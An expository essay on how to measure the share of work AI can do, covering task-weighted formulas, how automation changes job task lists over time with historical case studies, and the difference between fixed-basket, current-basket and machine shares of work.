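# Measuring the share of work AI can do when automation changes the jobs

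## Tasks, jobs and the share that AI can do

Measures of automatable work estimate how much of the work in an economy, an occupation or a firm AI systems can do. Economists and AI companies publish these measures, usually as percentages. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) names the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the IMF and the World Economic Forum among the international bodies that rely on them to describe which workers AI may affect. The usual method is to list the tasks that make up the work, decide how much each one counts, and judge which of them AI can do. This works well enough for a single date, but it is difficult to use over time because employers who automate a task stop asking people to do it, and the task then drops off the list.

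As automation removes a task from a job, later surveys of that job record less of the task. In 1977 the US Department of Labor's Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a catalogue of jobs, included among a file clerk's tasks "May operate keypunch to enter data on tabulating cards". In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared that catalogue with the database that had replaced it by 2018. They found nothing close to the keypunch task in the later description, but they did find a new task, entering data into computer systems. If an analyst in 2018 had estimated the share of a file clerk's work that machines could do, the estimate would have covered only the remaining tasks and the new one. It would have left out keypunching, which clerks no longer did because computers had made it unnecessary.

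### Exposure, use and displacement

A task is a unit of work activity, such as reconciling accounts, that a person or a machine can carry out. An occupation is a category of jobs that share a title and, roughly, a set of tasks. Most American research takes both from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 pairings of an occupation with a task. O\*NET links its task statements to more than 2,000 detailed work activities and groups these into 325 intermediate and 41 general ones, so analysts can compare similar work across occupations even when the task statements are worded differently. The department updates the database every year from surveys of workers and, for some occupations, of experts, but each release renews only part of it. Version 31.0 brought new task ratings for 205 occupations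 and emerging tasks for 49. At that rate a full round takes four or five years, so an occupation's description may be well out of date when somebody scores it.

Exposure is a judgment that AI could do a task or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Mouchel and colleagues ask whether access to a current AI system could cut the time a task takes by at least half at equal quality. They took this test from Eloundou and colleagues, who used it in 2023 to rate the O\*NET tasks. Observed use is evidence from usage records or surveys that people use AI for a task. Displacement means that a machine takes over a task and people stop spending time on it.

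A task can be exposed without anyone using AI for it. The worker may have no access, or connecting the system to the company's data may cost too much. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) cites Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that actual use covers far less of an occupation's activities than capability ratings predict, even in occupations rated near the top. Mouchel and colleagues matched O\*NET tasks to Massenkoff and McCrory's records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models, and only 7.6% of the tasks had a usage score above zero. That figure understates use because it leaves out rare uses and all use of other companies' products. Using AI for a task also doesn't establish that the task is exposed. If someone consults a chatbot about a two-hour task and saves ten minutes, the task falls far short of the test for exposure.

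Exposure and use do not necessarily lead to displacement, because a person who drafts letters with AI may keep drafting letters. The effects on employment also vary. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early evidence and reports effects smaller than 1% in Denmark, while US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%. Measures of exposure and use can also miss displacement. *Who Delegates to AI?* gives the example of gas plant operators and railroad conductors, who are overlooked in exposure ratings based on language models because a different technology affects their work. Similarly, a chatbot provider's logs do not cover systems that companies run in-house.

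Losing a task is also different from losing a job. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment as separate stages. Computers took over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and stock and inventory clerks, but employment in the two occupations moved in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson estimate that between 1980 and 2018 the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million. They attribute the difference to the tasks that remained. Accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, which fewer people are qualified to do, while inventory clerks kept the counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. More people could therefore become inventory clerks, and pay in that occupation fell.

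### A weighted sum

The automatable share turns judgments about many tasks into one number:

S = Σ wᵢ aᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of task i, usually its share of working time, wages or cost, and the weights add up to 1. The score aᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how far AI can do the task. The list of tasks together with the weights is the basket. Mouchel and colleagues' index for an occupation has this form. Their weights approximate the share of working time spent on each task. Their scores are 1 for a task that a general-purpose AI system can speed up enough on its own, ½ for one that would need further software, integration or image understanding, and 0 for the rest. They also publish a version that adjusts the scores to usage data. They warn that the index is not the share of an occupation that employers will automate.

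An invented clerk makes the arithmetic plain. She spends 40% of her time keying in amounts, 35% filing and 25% answering queries. Software can do all of the keying, half of the filing and none of the queries, so

S = 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.575.

S can change when the scores, the weights or the list of tasks change. If a new version of the software can handle a fifth of the queries, S rises to 0.625. Scores can also change while the software stays the same, if raters adopt a different rule. The ½ in Mouchel and colleagues' scale is a convention that no data can confirm or refute, and it determines whether more or fewer workers count as exposed in their index than in the 2023 ratings.

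Suppose instead that the software stays the same and the work changes. If the clerk now spends 20% of her time keying and 45% on queries, S falls to 0.375. If her employer hands all the keying to the software, that task leaves the list. If she then divides the freed hours between filing and queries in their original proportions, filing takes 58% of her time and S drops to 0.29. That is half its original value, even though the software is doing more of the office's work than before. An analyst who kept the original basket of tasks and time shares would still report 0.575, so anyone building such a measure has to choose which basket to use.

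When a task disappears, its weight in the formula falls to zero. New tasks are harder to handle because the earlier figure includes no weight or score to compare them with.

### Why automation changes the list

Labor economists have a model in which automation itself causes changes of this kind. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, trace it to a 1998 paper by Zeira and credit Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) with first using it systematically to analyse inequality. Autor, Levy and Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which a programmer can write out as step-by-step instructions, and help people with problem-solving and complex communication. Acemoglu and Restrepo later generalised the model and added new tasks to it.

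Making any product takes many tasks, and in the model each task goes to the worker or machine that can do it at the lower cost. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, compares the wage divided by the worker's output with the cost of the machine divided by the machine's output. If a clerk earns $20 an hour and processes ten forms an hour, each form costs $2, so software that processes a form for 50 cents gets the task. Automation is the arrival of equipment or software that can do a task at a lower cost than the people who used to do it. The table shows a product that takes ten tasks, A to J.

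| Stage | Machines do | People do |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A, B, C | D, E, F, G, H, I, J |
| Software becomes cheaper than people at D and E | A, B, C, D, E | F, G, H, I, J |
| The product gets cheaper and sells more | A to E, more of each | F to J, more of each |
| New tasks appear | A to E | F to J, and also K and L |

Economists call the loss of D and E the displacement effect. Through the productivity effect, the firm's savings on D and E let it sell more, so it needs more of the work that people still do. New tasks also bring people back into production. Acemoglu and colleagues mention technical work that new machinery makes possible, and new functions in programming, integration and customer service.

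These effects need not balance. When a machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, it still displaces them fully but saves little; Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so". The two forces that directly change the list of tasks, automation and the creation of new tasks, both appear to be large. In US data for 500 groups of workers from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues found that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12% and its hours per person by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. The model makes the simplifying assumption that a machine and a person are perfect substitutes within a task, which suits welding better than dealing with customers, some of whom would rather talk to a human.

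The effect of recomposition, meaning any change in what work consists of, on S depends on which tasks gain and lose weight. In the task model, these changes are correlated with the scores. People stop doing D and E because those tasks' scores rose. F to J gain weight because machines are not yet the cheaper way to do them, and K and L go to people for the same reason. A rise in the scores therefore raises S, and employers' response then lowers it. If recomposition had nothing to do with technology, it would add weight to exposed and unexposed tasks alike, and it could be treated as noise because its effects on S would tend to cancel across thousands of tasks.

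The pull can also be upward. When AI speeds up a task that people still do, the task becomes cheaper. Its weight then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily people shift toward a task when it becomes cheaper relative to others. Restrepo works this out for automated tasks, and the same logic applies to tasks that AI only speeds up. The cheaper task's share of costs falls if the elasticity is below one and rises if it is above one. If the share rises, a basket with cost weights would show S rising further.

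The evidence that work has shifted away from what machines can do is fairly strong for computers and weaker for AI. Autor and Thompson classed as routine 66% of the tasks that disappeared from US job descriptions between 1977 and 2018, and 17% of the tasks that appeared. For AI, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares occupations across European workplaces. Occupations with more AI use also have more workers who report that technology has changed their tasks (rank correlation 0.92), and in the occupations with the highest use, more than 60% of workers report such changes. This correlation does not show that AI caused the changes, since occupations that adopt AI early may also adopt other technology early.

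Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, extracted the tasks from 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and rated them for exposure to generative AI. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Part of the fall came from reallocation, as employers advertised fewer of the more exposed kinds of job, and part came from redesign, as they asked for different tasks in the same kinds of job. Wang and colleagues conclude that an occupation's exposure is not fixed. The study does not establish that AI caused all of these changes, since the rise ended months before the release of ChatGPT. Postings also record what employers ask for, which may differ from what the people they hire do.

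The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) shows the mechanism in more detail at a single workplace. It describes two departments of Cabot Bank, a large American bank that in 1994 began photographing checks and reading the amounts with software. Downstairs, in deposit processing, each proof machine operator had removed the staples, keyed in the amounts and tracked down errors. By 1999 the software could read the amount on about 57% of checks. Managers split the rest of the operator's work into separate jobs: preparing the paper, keying the amounts that the software could not read, and tracing errors on a screen ("image balancing"). The number of workers per million checks fell from 67 to 53. Nobody was laid off, because the bank had more checks to process. The growth in checks came from buying other banks rather than from the productivity effect.

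Upstairs, where clerks dealt with overdrafts, stopped payments and suspect signatures, managers instead merged narrow jobs into broad ones, so that one clerk handled every problem on a given account. They planned this change with the same imaging system in mind but made it before the system was running. The new job design alone cut the staff needed from 650 to 530, and a year after imaging arrived the number was 470. Even if check-reading software had scored perfectly in 1994, an analyst could not have used that score to predict either department's tasks four years later.

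## How past automation changed what jobs consist of

Cabot Bank rebuilt its check-processing jobs within about five years, but one bank is a poor guide to how quickly a task list for a whole economy goes out of date. Economic historians have longer records: an 1890s government survey of workshops and factories, newspaper job advertisements, and the job titles that Americans wrote on their census forms. In the advertisements and the census, an average of 1% to 2% of job titles turned over each year. But most of the change in tasks happened within jobs that kept their titles.

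### From hand to machine production

In 1894 Congress asked the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how machinery affected labor and the cost of production. His staff took five years and published *Hand and Machine Labor* in 1899. They assembled 672 pairs of producers. Both producers in a pair made the same narrowly defined product, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes, but one used traditional hand methods and the other used machines. Agents recorded every operation in order, with the workers who did it, the hours it took and the source of power. They also noted which machine operations corresponded to which hand operations.

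Wright thought the results were too complex for anyone to add up. More than a century later, in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019), Atack, Margo and Rhode added them up for 610 pairs of manufacturers. Together, these manufacturers had 7,152 hand operations and 12,473 machine operations. The table shows averages across products.

| What happened to the operation | Share of hand operations | Share of hand labor time | Share of machine operations | Share of machine labor time |
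|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanished | 4% | 3% | – | – |
| Carried over one to one | 67% | 60% | 46% | 56% |
| Split, merged or both | 28% | 37% | 21% | 28% |
| New | – | – | 33% | 16% |

Nearly all of the hand operations survived in the factory in some form, but the factory had divided or combined more than a quarter of them, so an analyst with a list of the hand operations would have had to match those again. The larger gap in the list would have been the new operations, which made up a third of the factory's operations but, since many were brief, only 16% of its labor time. About 15% of the new operations consisted of running steam engines, and roughly another 20% of supervising workers and inspecting or packing the goods. About 36% of the new operations used steam power, so it would be a mistake to score new tasks at zero simply because they are new.

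For the laced shoes, the shoemaker performed 72 operations and the factory performed 173, 80 of which used steam. Measuring each customer's feet and carving wooden lasts, the forms around which he built the shoes, took the shoemaker 54 minutes a pair. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes from outside suppliers, who turned them on lathes. An analyst who followed only shoe producers would therefore have seen last-making disappear, even though suppliers were still doing it.

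The factories needed about a seventh of the labor time to make the same quantity of product. Where one hand operation matched one factory operation, the factory version took 18% as long on average, though the savings varied. Atack and colleagues estimate that gaining steam power was associated with a further cut of about two-thirds in an operation's time, compared with operations on the same product that did not gain it. (The coefficient on the logarithm of time is −1.13, and e^−1.13 is about 0.32.) The estimated cut falls to 57% when they control for how long the operation took by hand, and they don't present either figure as the causal effect of steam.

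When automation saves more time on some operations than on others, their shares of the total time change even if the list of operations stays the same. Suppose two operations each took an hour by hand. If a factory cut one to 30 minutes without steam and the other to about 10 minutes with steam, the second operation's share of their combined time would fall from a half to about a quarter.

Comparisons of the weights also have to account for the fall in total labor time. Atack and colleagues infer that new operations raised the demand for labor on balance, because they took up five times as large a share of labor time as the abandoned ones had. But the total labor time for a given quantity of product fell to a seventh of its former level, so the new operations used roughly 2% of the original hand time, against 3% for the abandoned ones. Manufacturing employment grew because factories sold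 far more goods.

These figures can't give a yearly rate of change because the agents compared two methods of production, often in the same years, rather than two dates. The agents also didn't draw a random sample. Where no comparable hand workshop survived nearby, they used old records or, in 13 cases, went to workshops abroad. The count of operations also depends partly on how finely the producer divided the work. The typical worker performed two operations under hand production and one in the factory.

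### What employers asked for, 1950 to 2000

In *The Evolution of Work in the United States*, Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2019) extracted 7.8 million job advertisements from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They used those from 1950 to 2000 to measure how tasks changed, by counting words that indicate five kinds of task. For example, "bookkeeping" and "calculating" indicate routine cognitive tasks, "operating" and "controlling" indicate routine manual tasks, and "researching" and "designing" indicate nonroutine analytic tasks. To avoid mistaking changes in vocabulary for changes in work, they used software that finds words appearing in similar contexts, so they could count "innovative" as a synonym of "creative" when employers came to prefer "innovative".

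Words for routine manual tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.06 per 1,000 words of advertising, and words for routine cognitive tasks from 1.99 to 0.89. Words for nonroutine analytic tasks rose from 2.86 to 5.48. Each of these changes could come from reallocation, with employers hiring for different jobs, or from redesign, with employers asking for different things in the same jobs. To separate the two, Atalay and colleagues wrote the change in the average frequency T of a kind of task word as

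T(t) − T(1950) = Σ θⱼ(1950) [Tⱼ(t) − Tⱼ(1950)] + Σ [θⱼ(t) − θⱼ(1950)] Tⱼ(t)

where θⱼ is the share of workers in job j and Tⱼ is the frequency of the words in advertisements for that job. The left-hand sum holds the mix of jobs at its 1950 level and measures redesign, and the right-hand sum measures reallocation. Of the fall of 0.85 in routine manual words, redesign accounts for 0.77 and reallocation for 0.08.

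Across all five kinds of task, redesign accounts for 88% of the change. Broad job categories would inflate that share, because a shift from one job to another within the same category would count as redesign. Atalay and colleagues therefore did the calculation with detailed occupation codes and again with individual job titles, and got 88% both times.

This is a problem for anyone maintaining a basket, because the easy way to update it is to reweight the occupations using government employment statistics and leave their task descriptions unchanged. In the newspaper data, that would have captured only about an eighth of the change.

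The pace of change differed greatly between jobs. In advertisements for cashiers, routine cognitive words fell from 4.3 per 1,000 in the 1950s to 1.4 in the 1990s, a period when shops introduced bar-code scanners, while words for dealing with people nearly doubled. Advertisements for machinists hardly changed for three decades. Then, as computer-controlled machine tools spread, routine manual words fell by more than a third between the 1980s and the 1990s. Real estate sales barely changed, with words for dealing with people, the core of that job, at 11.2 per 1,000 in the 1950s and 11.1 in the 1990s. The pace also varied by decade. About two-thirds of the half-century's fall in routine cognitive words came in the 1950s, and nearly half of the rise in nonroutine analytic words came in the 1990s.

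Nearly 40% of the job titles that were most common in their occupation in the 1950s had disappeared from job advertisements by the 1990s, including linotype operator and office boy. More than 45% of the most common titles in the 1990s had not appeared in advertisements in the 1950s, including nurse practitioner and telemarketer.

The 88% estimate warrants caution. When Atalay and colleagues tested their software on recent online advertisements, it assigned the same detailed occupation code as the data supplier only 36% of the time. Such errors blur the differences between occupations and could make reallocation look smaller than it was, though the calculation with job titles avoids part of the problem. The newspapers also carried relatively few advertisements for construction, factory and transport work. Geography seems to matter less, since the tasks in online advertisements from the 2010s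 differed only slightly between New York and Boston and elsewhere.

### Job titles that did not exist in 1940

The census covers blue-collar work much better, and respondents describe their jobs in their own words. The US Census Bureau classifies their answers using an index of about 35,000 occupational titles. When its coders keep meeting a title that fits no entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions of the index up to 2018 to find the additions. They estimate that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

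Much of the work went into deciding which titles were new. The bureau often rewords old titles and does not mark the additions, so Autor and colleagues matched similar titles by computer and checked the results by hand. They counted a title as new if it added a specialization, a method or tool, or a required qualification. They included "artificial intelligence specialist", which entered the index in 2000, but not "software applications developer", because "software developer" was already there.

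The 60% also rests on an assumption about how many people hold each title, which the bureau does not record. If 30 of an occupation's 100 titles are new, Autor and colleagues assign 30% of its workers to new work. They checked this against the 1940 census, whose original written answers are available. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the number rose less than proportionally, so the estimate could be too high. Delay causes an error in the other direction. Judging by how often the titles occur in books, the typical new title entered the index only in the decade its use peaked or the decade before. Anyone who waited for the index to change before adding a task to a basket would often add it late.

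The index doesn't help with the opposite problem, finding work that has disappeared, because the bureau keeps old titles in case somebody writes one down again.

Autor and colleagues also looked at where new titles appear. They compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations, and classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers perform and as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automation because it resembles the work of mail handlers. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation because it extends what nail technicians can offer. New titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents, whereas automation patents did not predict them. The same occupations often have both kinds of patent, but an analyst who looks for new tasks only where machines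 are replacing people will miss many of them. New work also shifted from production and clerical jobs before 1980 to professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services afterwards.

### Bank tellers and telephone operators

Two occupations can fare very differently when a machine takes over their most common task, and averages over thousands of job titles don't show this. American banks began installing cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines gave out cash and took deposits, which had been much of a teller's day. Yet the number of teller jobs did not fall as the machines spread, as the economist James Bessen pointed out in a 2015 article (reposted by the investment firm Finch Capital). The trade association CCIA, citing Bessen, gives counts of about 500,000 tellers in the 1980s and nearly 600,000 by 2010. Fortune (2026) describes teller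 employment from 1980 to 2010 as broadly stable.

According to Bessen, banks opened more branches because cash machines made each one cheaper to run. MX, a financial software vendor, reports that the average urban branch went from 21 tellers to 13. At that rate, banks would have needed about 62% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. The remaining tellers spent more time on customers' less routine needs and on selling financial products. So for three decades, the occupation's weight in employment statistics barely reflected the change in its tasks.

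The number of bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000, or about 22%, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, to a little over 340,000, and attributes the decline to digital banking, mobile apps and automation. Branch closures alone would be expected to cause most of that loss. The institute's figures imply about 490,000 tellers in 2010, well short of Bessen's nearly 600,000, so the two probably define tellers differently. A basket that took one year's weight from each source would therefore show a false drop in employment. An analyst tracking tellers would have had to revise the job's tasks before 2010 and its employment weight afterward.

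Telephone operators had fewer other tasks to turn to when their main one was automated. In 1920 about 2% of American working women were operators, and most of them connected local calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. With mechanical switching, callers used a rotary dial and equipment at the exchange connected the call. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) dated the change in each city using the archives of AT&T, the dominant telephone company, and some 26,000 newspaper pages. They then used complete census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare cities that had switched with similar ones that had not. After the change, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

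The job title of operator survived even here. Operators still handled long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. This work was more complex, and AT&T gave it to older and more experienced women. Switching equipment also needed technicians, who were mostly men. Callers took over part of the old task by dialing numbers themselves, and a basket of paid work doesn't include that unpaid work.

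The difference between the two occupations fits the task model. Cash machines took over part of a teller's work and saved banks enough money to expand the rest. Switching calls was nearly all of a local operator's job, and Feigenbaum and Gross find that the new equipment raised productivity too little to create much demand for other work. Young women who came of age after the change were as likely to have a job as those who came of age before it, but they worked as typists, secretaries or restaurant workers instead. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. A count of new occupations would have missed all of these changes. Women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later than similar women in other cities, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid occupations.

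The operators' tasks changed faster in a single exchange than across the whole network. An exchange switched to dial service in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation. Across AT&T's network, dial service reached 32% of telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchange changed over in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay partly to the many other activities that depended on the operators. A national basket reweighted every few years would have followed the change fairly closely, but a basket for one city's telephone company could have been accurate one day and mostly wrong the next.

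### How often a basket needs updating

The studies with dates allow a rough estimate of how fast a list goes out of date. If a constant fraction r of it goes out of date each year, the fraction out of date after n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the published totals, treating the gap between the 1950s and the 1990s as 40 years.

| Measure | Change over the period | Implied change per year | Implied change over five years |
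|---|---|---|---|
| Employment in titles added since 1940 (Autor and colleagues) | 60% in 78 years | 1.2% | 6% |
| Commonest 1950s titles gone by the 1990s (Atalay and colleagues) | nearly 40% in 40 years | 1.3% | 6% |
| Commonest 1990s titles absent in the 1950s (Atalay and colleagues) | over 45% in 40 years | 1.5% | 7% |
| Fall in words for routine cognitive tasks (Atalay and colleagues) | 55% in 50 years | 1.6% | 8% |
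| Fall in words for routine manual tasks (Atalay and colleagues) | 93% in 50 years | 5.3% | 24% |

Suppose an analyst can accept a list that is 5% out of date. If it goes out of date at 1.2% a year, she must revise it after a little over four years, which is about as long as O\*NET takes to renew its descriptions. At 5.3% a year, she must revise it in less than a year. The faster rate is more relevant to a measure of automatable work because it comes from tasks that machines were taking over. A list can look current on average but be badly out of date in the occupations that determine whether the automatable share rises or falls.

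Revising every occupation in the basket at the same interval would therefore waste effort on some and neglect others. Re-surveying real estate agents every year from 1950 to 2000 would have found almost no change in their work, while a ten-year gap in the machinists' record could have missed most of the change in theirs. It makes more sense to revise the most exposed occupations every year, and any occupation as soon as a large employer brings in a system that does its main task. We can't tell from these records whether AI will change jobs faster than scanners and machine tools did. Job postings from the past few years suggest that it may, but they cover too short a period to give a long-run rate.

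The rates could be too low or too high, because a job's title is an imperfect guide to its tasks. Tellers did rather different work in 2010 than in 1980 under the same title, so counting titles understates the change. It can also overstate change, because some new titles describe existing work. People worked as mental-health counselors before the Census Bureau added them to its index in 1970, and as sommeliers long before it added them in 2010, but there were too few of them to be listed.

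Advertisements have a different weakness, because they record only what employers chose to tell applicants. An employer may leave arithmetic out of an advertisement for a cashier because the till now does it, or because every applicant takes it for granted. If employers gradually stopped mentioning routine duties, mentions of those duties would have declined faster than the work itself. Advertisements also describe the jobs employers are filling rather than all the jobs people hold. Atalay and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the accumulated stock of jobs, and still found that more than four-fifths of the change occurred within job titles. They could not tell from the advertisements how long anybody spent on each task. Wright's agents did record those hours, but for goods that few people now make by hand. A basket weighted by working time needs the same information about present-day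 jobs.

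## Choosing which work the share refers to

Before listing tasks, an analyst measuring the share of work AI can do has to decide which work the share refers to. If she wants to know how far AI has come since 2020, she has to deliberately keep using the 2020 task list, however much jobs have changed. But to find out which of today's workers AI could affect, she needs today's tasks, and an out-of-date list would be a fault.

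### Three shares

The fixed-basket share is the automatable share of the work people did in a chosen base year. The tasks and weights stay as they were that year and only the scores change, so this share tracks AI progress. The current-basket share is the automatable share of the work people do now. Its tasks and weights change as people's jobs change, and it describes the exposure of today's workers. The machines' share of all work now done is the fraction of current work, by people and machines combined, that machines do. It describes the division of labor.

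In the notation used earlier, with year 0 as the base year:

- Fixed-basket share in year t = Σ wᵢ(0) aᵢ(t)
- Current-basket share in year t = Σ wᵢ(t) aᵢ(t)
- Machines' share in year t = Σ vᵢ(t) mᵢ(t)

The weights wᵢ cover only the work that people do. The weight vᵢ is task i's share of all work, whether people or machines do it, and mᵢ is the fraction of the task that machines actually do. The machines' share therefore depends on use, while the fixed-basket and current-basket shares depend on what AI could do, even if nobody uses it.

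### A worked example

In an invented economy, people work 100 hours a week, 60 on task A and 40 on task B. Machines become able to do A, so people hand it over and spend 50 hours on B and 50 on a new task, C. Then machines become able to do B too, and people hand that over and spend 60 hours on C and 40 on another new task, D. The machines cost a tenth as much as the people they replace, so the original output of A now costs the equivalent of 6 hours of labor, and the original output of B the equivalent of 4.

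| Moment | People's hours | Fixed-basket share | Current-basket share | Machines' share, by cost | Machines' share, at original labor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 60, B 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Machines become able to do A | A 60, B 40 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| People move | B 50, C 50 | 60% | 0% | 6% | 38% |
| Machines become able to do B | B 50, C 50 | 100% | 50% | 6% | 38% |
| People move again | C 60, D 40 | 100% | 0% | 9% | 50% |

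The fixed-basket share rises from 60% to 100%, but people still work 100 hours a week because they now spend those hours on work that was not in the basket.

The current-basket share rises when AI improves and falls when people adapt. In effect it measures the backlog of work that people still do although a machine could do it. In this example everyone adapts, so the share ends at 0%, which doesn't mean that AI is useless. Real employers adapt slowly and leave some exposed tasks with people permanently, so a high current-basket share can come from capable AI or from slow adoption.

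Machines put in no working hours, so their share depends on how the analyst values what they do. If the analyst uses what the machines cost, their share ends at 10 / (10 + 100), or 9%. This is the machines' part of all spending on work, and for a given output it shrinks as machines get cheaper. If the analyst instead values A and B at what people originally cost, and machines produce as much of both as people did at the start, the share is 100 / (100 + 100), or 50%. This figure reflects how much labor it would take to replace the machines.

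Output rarely stays the same when a task gets ten times cheaper. If customers wanted ten times as much of A and B, the machines would cost the equivalent of 100 hours of labor, and their share of the work would be 50% at current cost and 91% at the original labor cost. But nobody would have paid people to produce that much, so 91% greatly overstates the labor that machines have replaced. An analyst who publishes a figure for the machines' share should state the valuation and the output it assumes.

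Employers' estimates of how work is divided between people and technology have a similar problem. According to *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, a summary of a World Economic Forum report, employers estimate that people mainly do 47% of work tasks, technology mainly does 22%, and the two do 30% in combination. Technology's share is therefore between 22% and 52%, depending on how much of the combined work an analyst credits to it. Employers expect the three categories to be roughly equal by 2030. That forecast is also ambiguous, because employers might be estimating how many of today's tasks technology will have taken over, or how the tasks of 2030, some of which don't exist yet, will be divided.

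### Davidson's 2020 weights

Davidson (2023) centres on a fixed basket of cognitive tasks, each weighted by its economic value in 2020. The report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, is a forecast written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson's median estimate is that three years will separate the point when AI could "readily automate" 20% of these tasks from the point when it could readily automate all of them.

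A task's weight is the money people earned while doing it, divided by everything they earned:

weight of task T = Σ (hours person i spends on T × i's hourly wage) / Σ (earnings of person i)

An accountant on $50 an hour who spends ten hours a week reconciling accounts adds $500 a week to the top of that fraction. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does, so they include a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical work of fixing it. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson also defines the weight as the percentage by which GDP would rise if people did 1% more of the task. The two definitions agree if the economy allocates labor efficiently.

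"Readily" limits how much help the AI may need. Organisations must find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work, and must be able to finish within a year if they make it a priority. AI can "automate" a task, as opposed to performing it, only if there is also enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone doing it, though nobody actually has to be replaced. In the example, Davidson's measure would reach 100% as soon as machines could do B on a large enough scale, even though people would still be spending half their week on it.

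The scale requirement makes a fixed basket depend partly on current work. When people handed over A, they increased their hours on B from 40 to 50. Davidson notes that this kind of crowding makes a task harder to automate fully, because machines then have to match the larger output before they can replace everyone doing it. B keeps its 40% weight, but whether it counts as automated depends on how much of it people do now.

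Davidson uses the weights from a single year because automation shifts weight toward tasks that resist it, such as those in healthcare and education. If the weights changed over time, his question of how long the share takes to rise from 20% to 100% might have no answer. In the example, the current-basket share passes 20% twice and never reaches 100%.

With fixed weights, he can also convert a percentage into a sum of money. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it goes to labor, so AI that could do 20% of the work could add around $10 trillion a year. This estimate is rough, partly because some of that pay is for physical work and AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced.

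The weak point is that AI able to do every cognitive task of 2020 may be unable to do tasks that people have taken up since. Davidson concedes that this objection "has some force". He replies that an apparently new task is a new application of an old one that AI cannot yet do, so the model can represent it by giving the old task more weight. His reply is more plausible because by "task" he means the smallest subtask. For example, a social media manager has a new job title, but she writes, reads, plans and guesses what an audience will like, which people did long before 2020.

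But if every new task is made of old subtasks, as the reply suggests, then AI that can do all of the old subtasks should be able to do the new tasks too, provided it can also combine the subtasks. People in the example would then have had no C or D to move to. If some new tasks require something that no old task did, AI can reach 100% of the 2020 basket and still leave people with plenty to do. Davidson describes his endpoint as AI that could "collectively replace all human cognitive output". This is a claim about work at that future date, and it does not follow from the 2020 basket alone. He recognizes this and suggests that the requirements for training such an AI should cover any newly introduced tasks. The 100% mark would then refer to a longer list of tasks than the 20% mark, which refers to the work of 2020.

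The gap matters less if AI advances quickly. At the historical turnover of 1% to 2% of job titles a year, a 2020 basket would be only 10% to 18% out of date by 2030, though tasks that machines were taking over have changed faster.

Even a careful definition can be applied inconsistently. To show that his percentage is measurable in principle, Davidson proposes going through the tasks each person is performing "in each year", along with their pay, and asking whether AI could do them. Doing this with each year's tasks would give a current-basket share. His forum summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, weights tasks by their value in 2022 instead of 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* leaves out the year and describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of "all human jobs". A share of jobs can differ from a share of work, because if everyone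 in the example divides their week between A and B, machines that can do only A can do 60% of the work but nobody's whole job.

### "Most economically valuable work"

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition has no base year, and OpenAI did not say how to weight the work. If "most" means more than half and machines outperform people at any task they can do, whether the example meets the definition depends on which reading is used.

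| Work that the definition refers to | When machines in the example qualify as AGI |
|---|---|
| Work people did in the base year | When they become able to do A, and always afterwards |
| Work people do at the time | When they become able to do A, but no longer once people have moved; B brings the share only to 50% |
| All work being done, by cost | Never; the share ends at 9% |
| All work being done, at original labor cost | Not quite; the share ends at exactly 50% |

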